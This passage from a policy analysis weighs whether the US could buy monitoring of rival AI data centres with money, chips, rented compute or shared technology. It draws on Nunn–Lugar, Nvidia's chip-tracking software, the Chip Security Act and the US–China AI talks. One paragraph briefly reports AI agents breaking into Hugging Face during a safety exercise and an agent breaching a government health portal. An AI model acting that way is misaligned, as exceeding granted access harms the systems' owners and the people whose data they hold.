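| Monitoring equipment and better security | Fees and protection against theft | By freeing money for chips and keeping out the payer's spies | Only payments not yet made |
| Chips | Computing power it owns | Directly | No, once it has delivered them |
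| Computing time in another country | Computing power it rents | Directly, while access lasts | Yes |
| Technical knowledge | New methods | By helping with banned work as well as permitted work | No |
| Use of finished AI systems | Services for business, science or government | Less directly | Yes |

### Paying for equipment and security

Offering equipment would most closely resemble CTR. The payer would supply sensors and help protect the data centre's buildings and networks. The host would want this help if it feared theft, because a thief who copied a trained model could run it elsewhere.

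The two sides could also develop the sensors together, which might make the sensors easier to trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their work helped the two governments make progress on arms control. But neither government was buying access from the other, so the experiment is better evidence for joint research than for payment.

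Even aid spent entirely on fences and sensors can free money for computing. If the payer covers $100 million that the host had planned to spend on security, the host could use the savings to buy about 3,300 more chips, at an assumed $30,000 each. Those chips could complete a 10^24-FLOP job in about nine days. The harm would be smaller if the host could not find chips to buy or would not otherwise have spent the money on security.

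Better security would also make it harder for the payer's own intelligence agencies to break into the data centre, a drawback that fences at a plutonium store did not have. The United States faced a similar problem when it helped to protect warheads at Russia's submarine bases. A payer could reduce the problem by funding only the monitoring equipment, but then the host would gain less from the deal.

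### Selling chips to approved buyers

Chip sales are the nearest thing to an existing trade of access for oversight. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which the Biden administration launched. Data centre operators could volunteer for approval and accept strict compliance measures, and American companies could then export advanced chips to them. CSET discusses the programme as part of American policy towards the Gulf states, which are partners and customers, so its account does not show that a rival would accept the same terms.

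Nvidia has since added its own conditions. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers can use it to show American export officials which chips they have and where they are.

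The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what the penalties will be. It has not given a start date either, so it is hard to judge how much will change.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software uses a read-only program on each server to send data about the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. The program is open source, so customers can check what it does. It can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

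A commercial customer might accept this requirement to get the best chips. A rival government would have more to fear from a system that reports to an American company. Nvidia also announced the requirement three days before a Senate committee questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls. The company was responding to pressure from Washington and was not negotiating with a host over what access was worth.

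### What happened to H200 sales to China?

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. The US government approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The conditions on these sales did little to help anyone monitor the chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers for domestic use, and could not reduce the supply available to Americans. The Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The article does not list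 any requirement to check the chips' location after delivery.

The US government also collected money from chip sales to China, whereas under Nunn–Lugar it had paid for its rival's cooperation. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* says Huang had agreed to give the US government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China. The two figures may refer to different arrangements.

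Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, without explaining why. Beijing had already been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and AsiaOne reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

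Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Under the assumptions used earlier, any one of these companies could complete a job of 10^24 operations in three days. The United States therefore added to China's computing power without getting a way to see how the buyers used it.

### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make monitoring a legal condition of chip sales. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence act (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

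The bill would have the Commerce Department require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision to impose location checks on its customers makes the industry's objection less convincing.

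The bill may still allow weak monitoring. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March, which let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including signal checks and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. CTR teams also had to give notice, which gave site owners the same opportunity. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and the bill's final text may differ.

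Even perfect location checks would not let anyone switch off a chip that had gone to the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year, in which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. The seller could then stop the buyer from using the chip after delivery, and so keep some leverage. But the system would also give the buyer a strong reason to look for another supplier.

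The larger limitation is that the bill covers only chips subject to American export rules. A host could account for every imported chip while training a model on chips it had made itself. CTR audits were similarly limited, since they covered the aid but not the recipient's arsenal. Conditions on sales would be enough to verify a limit on a country's total computing only if the country had few other chips.

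### Renting out computing time

A payer could keep more control by renting computing time to the rival in a data centre outside the rival's territory. The data centre's operator could watch for large training jobs and cut off the customer if it found one. The rival would gain computing power without owning the chips.

American policy is moving the other way. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to computing abroad. Eastland describes it as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. Another bill attached to the defence act, the AI Overwatch Act, also aims to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in foreign data centres, and would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

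These restrictions are defensible if Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI. But computing time cannot be a reward for accepting monitoring if companies are not allowed to sell it. Washington could still offer to lift the restrictions later in exchange for monitoring, and China might then value that more than money.

So far, some buyers have accepted checks to obtain American chips, but no government appears to have paid a rival to allow monitoring of its AI computing, or to have supplied a rival with chips in return for general access to its data centres.

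### Why might sharing technology work better than money?

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* analyses a race between a leader and a laggard to develop a new technology. The winner gains most of the benefits, but everyone bears the risks. In the proposed bargain, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects what they do with it.

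The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but the laggard might not believe that the payments would continue. The laggard's bargaining power comes from its ability to rejoin the race, and it may lose that ability by staying out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is two years ahead and the laggard can compete only while the gap is less than four years. If the laggard takes the money and stops while the leader keeps working, the gap will grow to four years within two years. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, because the laggard can no longer threaten to race. A laggard that expects this will refuse the money at the start.

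If the leader shares enough useful discoveries, the gap may stay at about two years. The laggard can then resume the race if the sharing stops, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise even without a court or outside government to enforce it.

In the model, when the rewards for winning are high, a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind probably has too little to threaten the leader with, while one that is close may prefer to try to win.

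Neither side needs perfect monitoring. Suppose a secret project is worth 30 to the laggard, and the shared technology, which it would lose if caught, is worth 100. The laggard then does better to comply if the chance of detection is above 30%. The calculation changes if one undetected project could do irreversible harm. A 30% chance of detection might deter a calculating government, but it would fall well short of verifying that the government had complied.

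The result is theoretical, and the feature that makes the bargain believable also makes it risky. The shared technology has to keep the laggard close enough to race again, or the laggard loses its threat. The technology must therefore be related to the banned work, but if it is too closely related, the leader is helping its rival with the work it wants to stop.

Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not accepted the treaty's full bargain, but the case still shows how hard it is to share a technology for one purpose only.

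### What could a leader share safely?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear states promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. Access to the technology depended on accepting inspections. In the AI version, a first breach would lead to required corrections and closer monitoring.

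An essay in Lawfare argues that disarmament is much harder in an AI race than in a nuclear one. A government that cuts its arsenal can spend the savings on housing or health care. AI may bring civilian benefits as well as military power, so a government that held back could lose both. Sharing some of the civilian benefits might make up for part of that loss.

Others think that technical sharing would give too much away. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that keeping a discovery secret could matter even if it gives only a few months' lead, especially if AI progress speeds up. RAND accepts that there is some truth in the counterargument that secrecy may only delay a rival in finding the same thing. It sees less risk in discussing subjects such as risk management and the dangerous capabilities that should trigger a response.

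RAND is probably right about the risk. But guidance on risk management, some of which is already public, is unlikely to persuade a government to open its data centres to monitoring.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US–China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and access to American models. That might make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also remove two of the main things Washington could trade for monitoring.

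Access to finished AI systems may be the best compromise. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes if they join the agreement they propose. A country could use a model for medicine or administration without receiving the model or the methods behind it, and the provider could end the service after a breach. The offer would be worth less to a country that already had good models.

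### A contract to monitor one data centre

Suppose a payer offers $100 million, an invented price, to monitor a single data centre. The contract pays $20 million after a site survey, $30 million after the equipment is installed and working, and $10 million for each of five years of data. CTR paid its contractors by similar milestones, but here the last $50 million depends on the monitoring itself.

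| When the host withdraws | Spent if paid in stages | Spent if paid at the start | What the payer has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the survey | $20 million | $100 million | Knowledge of the site |
| After installation | $50 million | $100 million | Knowledge of the site and equipment it cannot use |
| After two years of data | $70 million | $100 million | Two years of data |
| After five years of data | $100 million | $100 million | All the data it paid for |

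Paying in stages cuts the loss from $100 million to $50 million if the host withdraws after installation. It also makes withdrawal less likely. Suppose the host values the secrecy it loses and the inconvenience of monitoring at $8 million a year. Under the staged contract, it gains a net $2 million each year by continuing. If it already has all the money, it saves the equivalent of $8 million a year by withdrawing.

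However, the margin is small. If a new military project raised the host's cost of being monitored to $12 million a year, the host would do better to leave. The payer could offer more for each year of data and less for the installation, but the host would then bear more of the risk that the payer stops paying.

The contract would also have to define working data carefully. If it required only that the sensors work 99% of the time, they could send no data for more than three and a half days a year, which is long enough for 10,000 H200s to complete a 10^24-operation job. The payer would do better to limit any single gap to a few hours and to send inspectors whenever a gap lasted longer.

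The host could also leave the sensors running and move the chips to another building. The payer would then receive accurate data about an almost empty data centre, much as the Pentagon built a plant to process rocket fuel that Russia had already used. To prevent this, the contract could require a minimum number of identified chips to stay on site and reduce the yearly payment if the host removed any without notice.

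Finally, the payment for data should depend on whether the sensors work, not on what they record. If the host lost its $10 million whenever the sensors detected a banned training job, it would have one more reason to disable them before starting one. It would be safer to set the penalty for a banned job in the agreement that limits training.

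## Would a rival such as China accept such a payment, and would Washington make it?

China would probably not open its data centres for money. It has little need for American money, and inspectors could learn things that would help Washington restrict China's supply of chips. China might consider a trade in which the United States relaxed its export controls and let Chinese inspectors into American sites, but Congress is moving to tighten the controls. Countries that host data centres for foreign customers would be easier to persuade, though monitoring them would reveal only part of the computing power available to China.

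### Russia in 1992 and China in 2026

| | Russia, 1992 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for money | Severe, with the economy collapsing and weapons workers at risk of going unpaid | Slight, with companies spending billions of dollars on chips |
| Wish to be rid of the asset | Strong for surplus missiles | None, as China wants more computing power |
| Fear of being seen | Strongest at warhead depots and weapons plants | Probably strong, as commercial and military work can use the same chips |
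| Existing treaty limits | INF in force, START signed | None on AI computing |
| Reciprocity | Mutual under the treaties, one-way under CTR | Beijing expects it |
| Payer's domestic support | A large Senate majority, but no new money | Little sign of any, and members of both parties want tighter chip controls |

The gap is widest on money. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, a year's sales would be $9.6 billion, more than the $8.8 billion that Congress authorised for the Pentagon's threat reduction work over 21 years, before adjusting for inflation. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be worth another $18 billion at the $30,000 each assumed earlier. These figures leave out buildings, electricity, staff and Chinese-made chips, so total Chinese spending on AI must be much higher.

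China is shorter of advanced chips than of money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up a domestic supply, and that they were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending American policy, and sales of $2.4 billion would be about 80,000 chips at the same assumed price, which is not a small number. But if he is right about the lag, Washington could offer China chips that it cannot yet make itself.

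Inspections would also carry a risk for China that Russia did not face. A full count of the chips in a Chinese data centre would show which American chips had arrived without a licence and how far Chinese chips had replaced American ones. American officials could use both facts to tighten export controls, and China would have little reason to believe a promise not to do so.

### Costly weapons and profitable data centres

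Surplus missiles earned Russia nothing, and Russia had to guard them until they were dismantled. By paying to dismantle them, the United States relieved Russia of an expense. A data centre, by contrast, earns money, so its owner does not want to give it up.

A company that rented out 10,000 H200s all year at an assumed $2 an hour each would bring in about $175 million before costs. With 23,000 chips, it would bring in roughly $400 million, as much as Congress allowed for all of Nunn–Lugar in its first year. Paying a country to switch off its chips would therefore cost far more than paying it to scrap missiles it no longer wanted.

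The argument is weaker against monitoring, because the data centre keeps running. The owner would lose only the customers who left to avoid being monitored, and some operating time while engineers installed the equipment. If a tenth of the customers left, the company with 10,000 chips would lose about $17.5 million a year, which a payer could afford to replace.

Even so, monitoring would not solve any problem that the owner of AI chips already had. Russia accepted audits as a condition of help it wanted for other reasons. The closest AI equivalent of a surplus missile is an outdated chip, which its owner can sell or throw away without foreign help.

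Russia did sell some of its weapons uranium, a valuable asset, but it had more than it needed. Neither Washington nor Beijing believes it has too much computing power. President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

### What help might China still want?

A government can profit from its data centres and still worry about what runs in them. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites both cases as reasons for the US and Chinese governments to talk.

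An accident of this kind could look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Beijing or Washington would reassure the other if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. China might value a quick and credible explanation, as well as better ways to test a model before release. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices.

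This is a good answer to the claim that China wants nothing from the United States, but it does not follow that China would grant access in exchange for safety help. Chinese engineers could learn a testing method in a meeting without opening a data centre to inspectors. The United States also benefits if Chinese models are safe, so a threat to withhold the method would not be very credible. Russia could count on American funding for its plutonium store at Mayak for much the same reason.

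Russia used American containers and fences to guard against thieves and terrorists, whom both governments feared. A Chinese developer may fear American intelligence at least as much as criminals, so it would be reluctant to let Americans design its security measures.

Beijing probably wants an end to new export controls most of all. "China needs to stop this spiral," said Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But China can press for that by restricting mineral exports. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. It could also restrict rare earths again, though Garcia Herrero thought that would wreck the trade truce. As long as China has this leverage, it has less reason to offer access to its data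 centres in exchange.

### Would American laboratories have to open too?

Under CTR, American auditors went to Russia, but no Russian auditors came to the United States. That made sense because the United States was supplying the equipment and the recipients were using it. In AI, the United States and China are building the same kind of technology, so an agreement would probably look more like the missile treaties, with inspectors travelling in both directions.

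Both governments already talk about reciprocity. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that relations should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Bessent called for "balance and reciprocity" in a speech on 10 November (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither man was talking about inspections, but it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting American monitors without sending its own to the United States.

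Mutual access could lower or raise the price, depending on what each side would learn. In the earlier model, the richer host needed a payment of 100, but the payer would offer at most 77. Suppose the payer lets the host inspect it in return. If this is worth 30 to the host, the payment it needs falls to 25. If the payer values the secrecy it loses at 45, the most it will offer falls to about 42. A deal is then possible at any price between 25 and 42.

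However, if the harm to the payer from being inspected is 70, it will offer no more than 23 and the deal fails. Mutual access can therefore replace most of a payment, but only if the payer is not too worried about being inspected.

American fears may well be that strong. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead in the AI race and "must stay ahead". The country that is ahead has more to lose from inspectors who can study its methods. The two sides could limit inspections to counting chips and measuring the size of training jobs. This would protect those methods, but each side would learn less.

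Suspicion of spies also makes a deal politically harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days that month after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. A President who proposed admitting Chinese inspectors to American laboratories soon after would have had a hard time in Congress. The laboratories belong to private companies, which would also want a say.

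Reciprocity would probably do more than money to win China's consent, but it would make Washington's harder to get.

### What the US–China dialogue covers

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. They also handle tariffs and the trade truce, so they are well placed to trade an economic concession for a security one. There is no sign that they have discussed such a trade for access to data centres.

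Trump and President Xi Jinping announced the dialogue's next steps after their summit in Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a separate channel will handle AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government said it would take place in November.

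The incident channel is the more concrete part. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA what it would need:

1. Each government requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Technical staff on each side handle the messages, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions.

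Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the threshold to involve serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Before the November summit, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, pointed out that an "incident" might mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. He also noted that it was unclear who would answer on each side.

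Such a channel would provide transparency but not verification. Each government would learn only what the other chose to report, and neither could report an accident that a company had hidden from it. The channel could still lead to some access. After a serious incident, one side might ask to see records of the agents' actions, and the other might share them to prove that it had not ordered an attack.

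Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

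The understanding would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but could rarely tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (“The China–US AI dialogue begins”) that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced any agreement on inspections.

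### Should the talks cover the pace of development?

Many specialists want the dialogue to stay modest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This matches Stafford and Trager's model of a technology race, in which a laggard close behind the leader may prefer to keep racing.

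Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests starting with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, expects no major breakthrough but thinks a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

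Recent military talks support their caution. In November, the American and Chinese armed forces discussed crisis communications in Washington and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed with one another, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If the two governments are struggling to finish that memorandum, they are unlikely to agree soon on who may enter a data centre.

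Others think modest talks would fail to address the main danger. Scher and colleagues want to ban large training jobs altogether. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

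They argue that a hotline is useful only once someone has noticed that something has gone wrong. If a future system could do irreversible harm before either government called the other, safety would depend on what developers were allowed to build and how fast.

Gilad Abiri takes a position between these two in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"). He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared duties could delay a model that failed its tests without limiting how much computing anyone used. Each government could enforce these duties on its own companies, so neither would have to admit foreign inspectors at the start.

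The advocates of modest talks are probably right about what the two governments will agree to in the next year or two, though this does not answer the argument that it may be too little. For now, it restricts what a payment could buy. Without an agreed limit, inspectors could count chips in a Chinese data centre but would have no rule to check the count against. Washington might still want the information, but Beijing would see the inspections as intelligence gathering.

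### What would Congress allow?

In 1991 Senator Biden could defend paying Moscow as "assisting ourselves" because the money paid for destroying weapons aimed at the United States. A payment to monitor Chinese data centres would leave every chip in place. Some members of Congress disliked aid to a collapsing Russia, and aid to a rich competitor would be much easier to oppose.

Chips would be worth more to China than cash, but Congress is turning against selling them. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored a bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips. Nvidia lobbied against it in 2025 with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's annual defence act. A year later, lawmakers were preparing measures for the act that would go further. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, summed up one of them as "Don't send chips to China", Eastland reports.

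The new measures may be hard for Trump to block. Darrell West of Brookings argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the defence spending and will have to sign almost anything attached to it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He spoke before reports of Senator Scott's approval, so the odds have probably improved.

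One of the measures would give Congress more oversight of licences to sell advanced chips to China. A President who wanted to trade chips for monitoring might then have to persuade Congress as well as Beijing. Chinese negotiators would have reason to doubt any promise of a multi-year supply of chips, just as recipients of Nunn–Lugar aid had reason to doubt promises of money that depended on a yearly vote.

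The November elections probably make such a trade harder still. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and many of them have promised to investigate Nvidia's chip sales and AI companies. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. That may help politicians who want to regulate American AI, but it is weak evidence of whether voters would support paying China to accept monitoring.

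The administration is more flexible. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, says the United States is not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and is open to a bargain of some kind. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. He has said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He could see an inspection agreement as either, depending on who described it to him.

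Beijing's public statements give little indication of what it would accept. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with a new American rule in November and threatened countermeasures. Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington. A UN inspectorate would fit that position better than American auditors, though Guo did not propose one. According to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*, the Chinese embassy in Washington also plans to meet newly elected members of both parties, so Beijing seems to expect Congress to matter more.

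### Paying third countries instead

A country that hosts data centres for foreign companies has less to hide than China. It may also lack the staff to check who uses them or the skills to protect them from theft. The United States could pay for monitoring equipment, security and training for local regulators, which would resemble CTR's later work outside Russia.

Washington might begin with the countries covered by the November rule on remote access to computing. The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. A host that accepted monitoring might get its chips sooner, and the monitoring would reveal few of its own military secrets. In the earlier model, its gain from the project could exceed its loss from being monitored. It would then need little or no payment beyond the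 equipment.

What the payer would learn about China is more limited.

| Question | Would monitoring the host answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many chips are at the site? | Yes |
| Which company is renting them? | Yes, but not always who is behind the company |
| How large is a training job? | Yes, with suitable equipment, if the whole job runs there |
| How many chips does China have at home? | No |
| What are Chinese developers running at home? | No |
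| Is China obeying a limit on its total computing? | No |

Who the real customer is may be the hardest question that monitoring could help to answer. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. A sensor can measure a training job accurately without showing who ordered it. The host would need trained investigators to check who owned its customers and follow the payments.

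Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers use the equivalent of a million H200s, of which 100,000 are abroad. Perfect monitoring in every host country would cover a tenth of the total. The 900,000 chips in China could run 90 training jobs of 10^24 operations at once and finish them all in about three days. If developers moved half of their overseas computing back to China to avoid monitoring, the share covered would fall to a twentieth.

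Monitoring hosts would be more useful if China were so short of chips that its developers had to run their largest computing jobs abroad. American policy is meant to stop them from doing that. The better the policy works, the less Chinese activity monitors will see, though they could still catch companies that broke the rules.

Accepting American help could also damage a host's relations with China. In November a reporter asked Mao Ning, another Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine countries. She replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) (“Foreign ministry: no closed, exclusive circles in AI”). Ukraine's experience with its laboratories shows how a rival can use American technical help as the basis for an accusation. A host might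 protect itself by running the equipment with its own staff and giving Washington and Beijing the same reports. Washington would then have to decide whether to pay for information that China would also receive.
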